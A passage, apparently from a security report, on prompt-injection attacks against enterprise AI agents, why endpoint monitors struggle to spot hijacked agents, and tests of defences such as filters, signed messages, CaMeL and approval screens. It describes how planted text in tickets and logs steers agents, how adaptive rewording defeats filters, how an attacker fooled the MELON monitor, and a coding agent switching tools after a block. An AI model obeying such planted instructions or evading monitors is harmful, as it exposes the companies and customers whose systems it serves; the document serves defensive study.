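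As with Agentjacking, Tenet recommends the kind of control software it sells. Jeff Brown, a faculty member at the security advisory firm IANS, gives less product-specific advice in IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026). He points out that outsiders can also put text into intrusion alerts, phishing mailboxes, fraud alerts and support tickets. He advises companies to treat all such systems as open to anyone and to limit what an agent may do with what it reads there.

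### Why monitors struggle with a hijacked agent

Kaspersky, which sells endpoint monitoring, explains in *Practical attacks on corporate AI agents* (2026) why these attacks are hard to detect. Security tools look for malicious files, known commands and suspicious sequences of actions. They can often detect even new malware because it searches for documents in bulk, opens stores of saved passwords or sends data to an outside server from an unknown program. But a coding agent may run scripts, read configuration files that contain passwords and install packages as part of its normal work. The attacker's instructions don't provide a reliable signature either, because the same request can be worded in thousands of ways in many languages.

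Monitors can react when an agent does something dangerous. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines a week of alerts from customers' Windows machines in June 2026. Sophos' software repeatedly blocked coding agents that were probably doing legitimate work. Measured by the number of machines affected, 56.2% of these blocks concerned access to credentials and 28.8% running commands or programs.

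In one case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from its official website using a built-in Windows tool that attackers often use for downloads, and Sophos blocked it. Codex then tried a second such tool, and Sophos blocked that too. Switching methods after a block used to be a good sign of a human intruder.

The trouble is therefore that alerts become less informative. Suppose one in 10,000 agent sessions is under an attacker's control, and a detection rule fires in 90% of those. If the rule also fires in 2% of normal sessions, the share of alerts that are real is:

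(0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.45%

An analyst would have to examine more than 200 alerts to find one attack. If normal software set off the same rule in only 0.01% of sessions, nearly half of the alerts would be for real attacks. These numbers are invented, but the effect is general. The rule catches as many attacks as before, but it is much less useful because the agents' normal work resembles an attack.

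Attackers have begun to benefit from this. The security company Elastic studied confirmed intrusions between April and September 2026 and found attackers running commands through Claude Code and ChatGPT's desktop application. According to DQ Channels' *Elastic threat report reveals how hackers exploit trusted software*, one command read an internal document about the victim's systems and then extracted saved passwords. The report does not establish that planted text was involved, so it is evidence that AI applications give attackers cover, not that anyone smuggled instructions.

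Darktrace, which sells behavioural detection, is more optimistic about it. Its *Testing a prompt injection attack against an enterprise AI agent* argues that a monitor can compare an agent's current behaviour with its past behaviour. That should work best for agents with narrow jobs. A ticket-sorting agent that had never contacted the record-management agent would stand out the first time it did. The comparison should work less well for coding agents, which do something new almost every day, and for newly installed agents, which have no past behaviour to compare.

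Kaspersky recommends sending agents' prompts, tool calls, commands and network traffic to a company's monitoring systems. This would fill the main gap in the access log, which records that an agent opened a ticket but not why. The reason may exist only in the prompt, which investigators can't recover unless someone saved it.

### Whether the risk is new

Several security writers think the novelty is exaggerated. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. The vendor Cynet, in its *1H 2026 Examination of Cyber Hostility and Operations*, writes that agents "didn’t invent this playbook" and describes them as one of many trusted tools that attackers have turned against their owners. Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, compares agents to employees who misuse legitimate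 credentials.

Their objection has historical support. Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988, and companies were giving people and programs too much access long before they had agents. Vervier's view that protocol pivoting is just prompt injection is a similar objection.

Security teams had also stopped relying on the perimeter. Under an approach called zero trust, a user or program gets no special trust for being on the company's network, and the system checks each request for access. Cloudflare (2026) describes a version in which access changes with the user's behaviour and the health of their device. A company that works this way already expects that an attack can start inside the perimeter.

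Zero trust limits the damage a deceived agent can do, because it encourages narrow permissions. But the attack in the ServiceNow test would have passed zero trust's usual checks, because the administrator and both agents were genuine. Identity and device checks would not have shown that the instruction to copy the ticket came from a low-privileged user. A behaviour check might have detected the attack if it covered agents as well as people.

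The insider comparison is similarly limited, because a dishonest employee has a motive and may act strangely over weeks, while a deceived agent is more like an honest employee who follows a forged request. Deceiving honest employees is also an old problem. Elastic found that 12 of 27 intrusions involving password-stealing malware began with ClickFix, a fake prompt that persuades a person to run a malicious command. Agentjacking tricks a coding agent in much the same way.

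Agents nonetheless change execution more than any other part of an attack. The attacker needs only text that a model accepts as a task, not a malicious file or a flaw in the usual sense. In 2021, a flaw called Log4Shell let attackers run code by getting a widely used logging library to record a particular string. The library's developers released a corrected version, which protected companies that installed it from the flaw. Cloudflare cannot issue an equivalent correction for Ghostjacking, because its log is accurate and the mistake happens when a model reads it.

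Attackers can also rehearse against a model more easily than against a person. SecurityWeek reports that Tenet used one AI session to develop an attack on another, and that each refusal revealed wording the target would accept. Attackers have long tested malware against antivirus products in private, but a fraudster cannot practise on an exact copy of the accountant they want to deceive. However, agents are less dependable than malware. Kaspersky notes that in the Nx attack, coding agents sometimes refused to search for secrets and the malware had to wait while they worked.

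Movement between agents is only partly new. Attackers have always exploited systems that trust one another, and human colleagues pass on forged requests too. But conventional software usually accepts a fixed set of commands from another program, which a developer can list and check, while an agent may accept any request it can understand. Internal firewalls are little help when both agents are supposed to communicate. Restricting which agents can call each other applies the same principle as a firewall, and it still works because it reduces what each agent can reach through others.

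The way attackers get in is only partly new. Phishing emails have always arrived through permitted channels, and the main change is that an agent may act on a message no employee has opened. Checking who can write to a system is still useful, but Ghostjacking shows that the check has to include the company's own security logs.

The remaining stages are mostly familiar, and so are the controls:

- Privileges come from access that somebody granted too freely. Separating the permission to read logs from the permission to change DNS records would have stopped the Cloudflare attack, whatever the agent believed.
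- Remote control is either absent or conventional, except in a live session with a hostile agent. Endpoint monitors and firewalls can still find malware that contacts its operator.
- Data still has to leave by some route. Tenet recommends blocking outgoing connections by default, which it says is enough to stop both the download of an attacker's package and the leak of data.

Limits on outbound connections work because they apply regardless of why a connection is made. They fail when data leaves by a route the company has approved, as with the Teams service in EchoLeak, or when it never leaves the platform, as in the ServiceNow test. They would not have prevented the DNS change either, because an agent that manages Cloudflare settings must be able to reach Cloudflare. An alert on every DNS change would have caught it within minutes, and many companies could set one up with tools they already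 have.

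## Which defences work against which step

Defences against the early steps of an attack mostly try to recognise planted text, which attackers can reword. Defences against the later steps limit what an agent can do even if it has been fooled. These have held up better in the few tests available, but they can also stop agents from doing the work companies want from them.

### Filters on incoming text

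An input filter scans a ticket, email or web page before the agent reads it and blocks anything that looks like a planted instruction. Most filters are small classifiers trained on examples of harmless text and known attacks. A company can add one without changing the agent.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, including four filters. For most of these, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues let the attacker adapt. In one method, a language model kept rewriting the planted text, learning from the results of earlier attempts. The table shows the defences most relevant to agents.

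| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted text from outside text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
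| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares the results | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

With the benchmark's fixed attacks, the rates for the first two defences had been as low as 1%.

The adaptive rates are close to a worst case. The attacker had plenty of computing power and could see each filter's score for how likely a text was to be malicious. Someone filing a ticket at a real company gets no such feedback, although they can practise on their own copy of any filter that is free to download. The tests used different benchmarks, so the table does not rank the defences.

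Many of the successful attack texts looked harmless. One presented the deletion of a file as a company's record-keeping policy. A filter strict enough to block such text would also block many genuine messages, especially at a help desk, where most tickets are requests for someone to do something.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, measured this cost with 60 tasks that an agent could finish only by following a helpful instruction from outside, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. Without any defence or attack, GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks. Protect AI's filter cut completion to below 2% on all four models in the main results, and PIGuard cut it to between 3% and 12%. PromptGuard 2 did little harm when there was no attack, but 27% of attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded, compared with 38% without a defence. (Three of the researchers had helped build PIGuard, so they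 had no obvious reason to make filters look bad.)

Better training has made some newer models much harder to deceive. The best recent evidence is *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study from November. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. They succeeded if they made the target model call a specified tool unrelated to the user's task.

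When Gemini 4 Argon attacked another copy of itself, the target held out in 87 of the 100 scenarios after 150 attempts, and in 66 after further attempts. The other six target models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, each held out in 10 scenarios or fewer. Weaker attackers almost never broke Argon within 150 attempts, so its safety depends partly on which models attackers can use.

The researchers chose mostly harmless tool calls, such as recording someone's blood pressure, to test whether a model would obey outside text, separately from whether it could recognise harm. This makes the results especially relevant to agent smuggling, where the request often looks routine. But they tested the Gemini models with Google's other protections switched off. In a separate test with those protections on, a different attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, with only 25 attempts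 at each.

Attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded more often when attackers could make more attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for coding tasks, in which the success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last figure would have been about 99%. Some tasks evidently resisted every attempt, but a company can't assume that its own tasks would.

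### Signed cards and messages

The next defences check who an agent is dealing with. A signature on an agent card lets a client confirm that nobody has altered the card since its publisher signed it. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for an agent framework, explains that without this check, a forged card could send an agent's requests to another address, remove a login requirement or advertise skills that the real agent lacks.

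A valid signature is useful only if the client knows whose signature to expect. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the client fetches the key to check a signature from a location given in the signature itself. The operator of a lookalike agent can therefore sign the agent's card with their own key and pass the mathematical check. As *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out, each company also needs a policy on which signers to accept, where to get their keys and what to do when a key is withdrawn.

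A signature on an agent's card does not make the card's text safe or the agent honest, because a hostile operator can sign a card that contains a planted instruction.

Signing the messages between agents stops an outsider from forging a message from the sorting agent or changing a genuine one on the way. But if a ticket deceives the sorting agent, that agent will sign the harmful request with its own valid key.

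A provenance record, which travels with a message and lists where the request came from, could help when an attacker's request passes from one agent to another. The system would also need a rule that uses the record, such as one that stops an agent from opening confidential tickets when the request came from a customer's message. Ordinary software should enforce that rule, since an attacker might get a model to make an exception.

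### Comparing a request with the original task

Context grounding, a defence proposed by Unit 42, checks whether a request still fits what the user asked for. In the ServiceNow test, it would probably have flagged the copying of a confidential ticket, because that had nothing to do with categorising a new one.

That defence works only if the system checks more than the hand-over between the two agents, which seemed routine. The system has to keep the administrator's original request attached to the job, in a form the agents cannot rewrite.

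Checking an agent's actions against the user's request is harder when the request is vague. "Deal with this ticket" could reasonably mean searching old records, emailing the customer or changing an account. If another model does the checking, an attacker can try to manipulate that model too. False facts can also get through, as most of Choi and colleagues' data injections did, because the agent's actions still match the request.

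Of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, MELON is the most similar to context grounding. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the tool results, so MELON raises an alarm. An attacker who knew how MELON worked could write instructions for the model to behave innocently whenever it was only summarising. The two runs then differed, and 95% of the attacks succeeded.

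Context grounding, like Darktrace's comparison with past behaviour, suits narrow jobs better than coding. A coding agent may find halfway through a task that it needs a new package, and a strict comparison with the developer's first request could block the installation.

### Separate teams and role-limited tools

A company can also prevent the sorting agent from calling the records agent. AppOmni recommends putting agents with different duties in separate teams, which would override the ServiceNow defaults that let agents find each other. If the platform enforces the separation, the attacker's wording makes no difference.

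Role-limited tools apply the same principle to actions. An agent that answers questions about orders might be allowed to read an order but not change it. The limit must cover every route to the action, including routes through other agents, so Meta's Rule of Two makes more sense when applied to a connected group of agents than to each agent separately.

Some links between agents have to stay, and an attacker can use those. If the sorting agent needs a customer's purchase history, it must be able to ask the records agent for it. The company can still make the request much narrower by having the records agent accept only a request for "purchase history", while ordinary software fills in the identity of the customer who filed the ticket. The attacker might then obtain their own purchase history, but not anyone else's.

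These limits take work to set up, and choosing them automatically can make an agent fail most of its tasks. Li and colleagues tested a defence called Tool Filter, which uses a model at the start of a task to predict which tools the agent will need and disables the rest. Agents using it completed between 2% and 8% of tasks whose later steps were hard to predict, even without an attack. A company that assigns tools by hand to an agent with a stable job should see far fewer failures, though it will have to revise the list when the job changes.

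### A test of four defences together

Paul and Nandy tried to measure how defences work in combination. They built a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. An orchestrator divided the work among agents that retrieved documents, ran code, analysed data, checked compliance and wrote the output. They defined 14 kinds of attack and wrote 50 attack texts for each.

An attack counted as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted role. The first row of the table shows the success rates when the agents' only defence was a standing instruction to reject unauthorised requests. Each later row adds the defence named, and the last combines all four.

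| Defence | Through user input | Through tool results | Between agents | Through the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with provenance records | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters on everything entering or leaving an agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Role-limited tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Alerts on unusual communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
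| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The results in the table are plausible. Signing messages should not stop a poisoned document, and it had no effect on attacks through tool results. Limiting each agent's tools to its role blocked every attempt to use a forbidden tool, but attacks between agents succeeded as often as before. In the successful attacks, the agents presumably broke their roles in other ways, such as by approving something they should have rejected.

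The exact rates are less reliable. For each attack, the paper gives the highest rate from three 2024 models. Paul and Nandy revised texts that failed against the standing instructions, but then used a fixed set and do not report revising any to get past the four new defences. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker who did revise them would succeed much more often, at least against the filter.

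The 91% reduction in attacks between agents, from 31% to 2.8%, is also hard to explain. Paul and Nandy argue that an attacker cannot forge a signature by planting text. But one of these attacks starts with a compromised agent that puts instructions in its own output, which it could sign properly. Signing would have stopped this attack only if the test messages lacked the sender's real signature, or if the receiving agent used the provenance record to reject them. Paul and Nandy say that receivers check signatures and quarantine unsigned messages, but they give no rule for judging messages with valid signatures.

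The 2.8% success rate reported for attacks between agents with signing is also hard to reconcile with the paper's account of what signing prevents. According to the paper, signing prevents three of the four kinds of attack between agents. The fourth floods the receiving agent with text to push its standing instructions out of the context window, and it succeeded 28% of the time. If signing stopped the other three completely and had no effect on this one, the average would be 28% ÷ 4 = 7%, more than twice the reported rate. The filters included a length limit meant to prevent flooding, but in the table row for the filters, the rate for attacks between agents stays at 31%.

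The overall result contains a different error. The paper says that all four defences together reduced the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. There were three kinds of attack in the first and last categories and four in each of the others, so the combined rate should be:

(3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14 = 3.2%

The same weighting gives the paper's 31.2% for the system without the defences. The mistake makes the defences look slightly worse than the table does, so it does not seem self-serving. However, none of the four combined rates works out to a whole number of successes in the 150 or 200 attempts that each category should contain. The study is reasonable evidence that different defences protect different channels, but its percentages are a poor basis for estimating a company's remaining risk.

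Signing and filtering reportedly added only 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second job with 15 messages between agents. False alarms could be a bigger problem, because the filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless text. If that rate applies to each message independently, about 30% of normal 15-message jobs would set off at least one false alarm (1 − 0.977¹⁵).

### Designs that expect the model to be deceived

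Another approach is to accept that outside text may deceive a model and to design the system so that this does little harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this. The principle behind them is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

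| Pattern | How it works | What planted text may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Affect the choice, if the text is in the request itself |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before reading outside text | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer about its own document wrong |
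| Dual LLM | A model with tools directs a model without tools and handles its answers only as named placeholders | Change the value behind a placeholder |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program before reading outside text | Change data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Affect the first action, before the removal |

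The help desk could use a version of the map-reduce pattern. The sorting agent would read the ticket but could return only one word from a short list, such as "billing" or "password". The request *R* would have only a few possible values, none of which could contain the attacker's text *A*. The attacker could still get the ticket sent to the wrong queue, but the records agent would never receive a sentence that it could mistake for an order.

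Paul and Nandy object that these patterns protect single agents and ignore trust between agents. The objection is fair for most of the paper's examples, which are single applications. But the map-reduce and dual LLM patterns split a job between models and restrict what one can pass to the other, so they work well for hand-overs between agents.

CaMeL, which Google and ETH Zurich researchers published in 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it works:

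1. A "privileged" model sees the user's request, but no outside text, and writes a plan.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the outside text and extracts what the plan needs. It has no tools.
3. Ordinary software carries out the plan and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before every tool call, the software checks whether its policy allows that data to be used in that way.

In the ServiceNow test, such a plan might have been to read the new ticket, choose a category and save that category. The ticket's text could have influenced the choice of category, but it could not have added a step to open another ticket.

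On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an agent without it. According to Narisetty and colleagues, none of the attacks it was designed to prevent succeeded, and it used 2.7 to 2.8 times as much text. In Li and colleagues' tests, though, CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models. No attack succeeded in those tests either, but that doesn't show CaMeL can protect an agent that is still able to do its work.

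Most of the difference comes from the tasks. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan as it learns more, whereas every task in AgentDyn does. Li and colleagues also told agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which removed one way to recover when a plan no longer fitted. Their own system, DRIFT, completed 30% to 37% of tasks on the three commercial models and was the most useful of the four system-level designs they tested. CaMeL will probably reduce the usefulness of a company's agents by an amount between the AgentDojo and AgentDyn results, depending on how predictable the agents' work is.

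CaMeL has security limits too. Its developers showed that an attacker could infer private data indirectly, for example by causing an error that occurs only if a secret has a certain value. CaMeL also doesn't try to stop a planted document from producing a misleading summary, because this requires no forbidden tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, which makes it difficult to prove how data will flow, and suggests a simpler, purpose-built language.

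Adopting CaMeL means rebuilding the agent, which a customer of a ready-made product usually can't do. Progent is easier to add because it can run between an existing agent and its tools and check each call against a set of rules. Ordinary software does the checking, but a language model writes the rules and can update them during a task, and an attacker may be able to influence that model.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent in three of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the writer of the rules. Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. A text designed to make the rule-writing model approve the harmful action succeeded even less often, at 2.6%. But Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls.

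The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is building a security product on the same principle, but they acknowledge the test's weaknesses. They used one attack template, written by hand. Disguising the harmful action as routine may also have made the agent less likely to carry it out, so the low rate could reflect a weak attack. They did not try an attack that used only actions the rules already allowed, the kind that worked against ServiceNow.

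Researchers have tested systems like CaMeL and Progent less severely than filters. None of the 12 defences in Nasr and colleagues' study was a system of this kind, and five of the study's authors had helped develop CaMeL. There is still good reason to expect such systems to do better, because an attacker can keep rewording text until a classifier accepts it, but rewording does not help if the agent's plan contains no step for sending email.

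### Checks at the last step

Human approval can stop an action that every earlier defence missed. This works only if ordinary software creates the approval screen from the tool call itself and shows the actual recipient, record or amount of money. In Choi and colleagues' test on coding agents, the explanation on the approval screen repeated the attacker's forged advice. Approval by chat message would have the same weakness if the model writes the message.

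The system must also verify who is approving, or an impostor can approve their own attack, as Costello did with BodySnatcher. Requiring approval in a separate app with its own login would have made this much harder.

Even an accurate approval screen may not tell the approver enough, because "Update ticket" is a normal action at a help desk. The approver would be more likely to notice the attack if the screen also showed that the text came from a confidential ticket and that a customer would be able to read it. Systems that track where data came from, such as CaMeL, could supply that information.

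People also get tired of approving things. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that overloaded reviewers may accept unsafe actions, though they do not measure how often. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious, the reviewer would see a malicious request about once every 200 working days. Asking only about unusual or irreversible actions would give the reviewer a better chance of catching it, but someone has to decide in advance which actions those are.

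Requiring human approval for every action would remove much of the benefit of having agents. Approval makes sense for buying shares, changing DNS records or creating an administrator account, but checking every ticket an agent categorises would save a person little work.

Software can check a model's output before it leaves the system. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), automated attackers tried to get models to disclose protected information. Every defence that relied on the model's own judgement eventually failed, and the strongest lasted 247 to 277 rounds. When software filtered the output, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks.

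Those attackers typed directly to a model, so the test did not involve planted text or a second agent. Output filtering should work well for passwords and keys that should never be sent out. It is less suited to customer records, because a help desk may send a record to one person but not to another, and the filter would have to check who was entitled to it. Filters can also miss output in an unusual format, as Copilot's did in the EchoLeak attack.

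### What official guidance requires

Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, and from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is advisory for most private companies unless a law, regulator or contract makes it compulsory. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI, AI 600-1, is voluntary.

The A2A specification sets requirements for software that claims to follow the protocol, but they are not law. "Must" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" an option. The first three rows below follow AI Era's *A2A Protocol*, an unofficial summary of version 1.0. The fourth comes from *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, part of the A2A project's 2025 documentation, and the last two come from *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*.

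| Measure | Strength |
|---|---|
| Use HTTPS, which encrypts the connection, in live systems | Must |
| Authenticate every incoming request | Must |
| Check the server's certificate | Should |
| Base permissions on the authenticated identity | Should |
| Verify a card's signature when it has one | Should |
| Sign the agent card | May |

Software can follow these rules without protecting anyone by default. In the AG2 framework, for example, developers have to switch on card signing and card checking separately.

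The two firm requirements protect the connection and establish who is calling, which would make forged messages and impersonation harder. They would not have stopped Unit 42's research assistant, because its client had chosen to call it. The project's guide to extensions, which add features to the protocol, addresses this kind of attack more directly. According to AGNTCY, it tells developers to treat extension data from outside parties as untrusted input. A company that wants to treat ordinary messages with the same caution has to build that into its own agents.

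### Defences matched to attack steps

The table puts the defences in the order that an attack would usually meet them. An attack need not include every step.

| Step in the attack | Defence that acts on it | How an attacker may get past |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text reaches the first agent | Input filter | Reword the text until the filter accepts it |
| The first agent obeys the text | Model training, or a plan fixed before the agent reads it | Keep trying, or change the data that the plan uses |
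| A hostile agent imitates a trusted one | Signed card, checked against a list of approved signers | Take over an approved agent, or wait to turn hostile |
| Someone forges or alters a message between agents | Signed messages | Deceive the real sender |
| The first agent passes on the attacker's request | Restricted answers, or comparison with the original task | Cause a wrong but permitted answer, or make the request fit the task |
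| A second agent uses tools or access that the first lacks | Separate teams, role-limited tools and rules on each tool call | Use a link or action that the company needs to allow |
| An agent takes a harmful action | Human approval through a separate channel | Make the action look routine to a busy reviewer |
| Data leaves the company | Output filter and limits on outgoing connections | Use an approved destination or an unexpected format |
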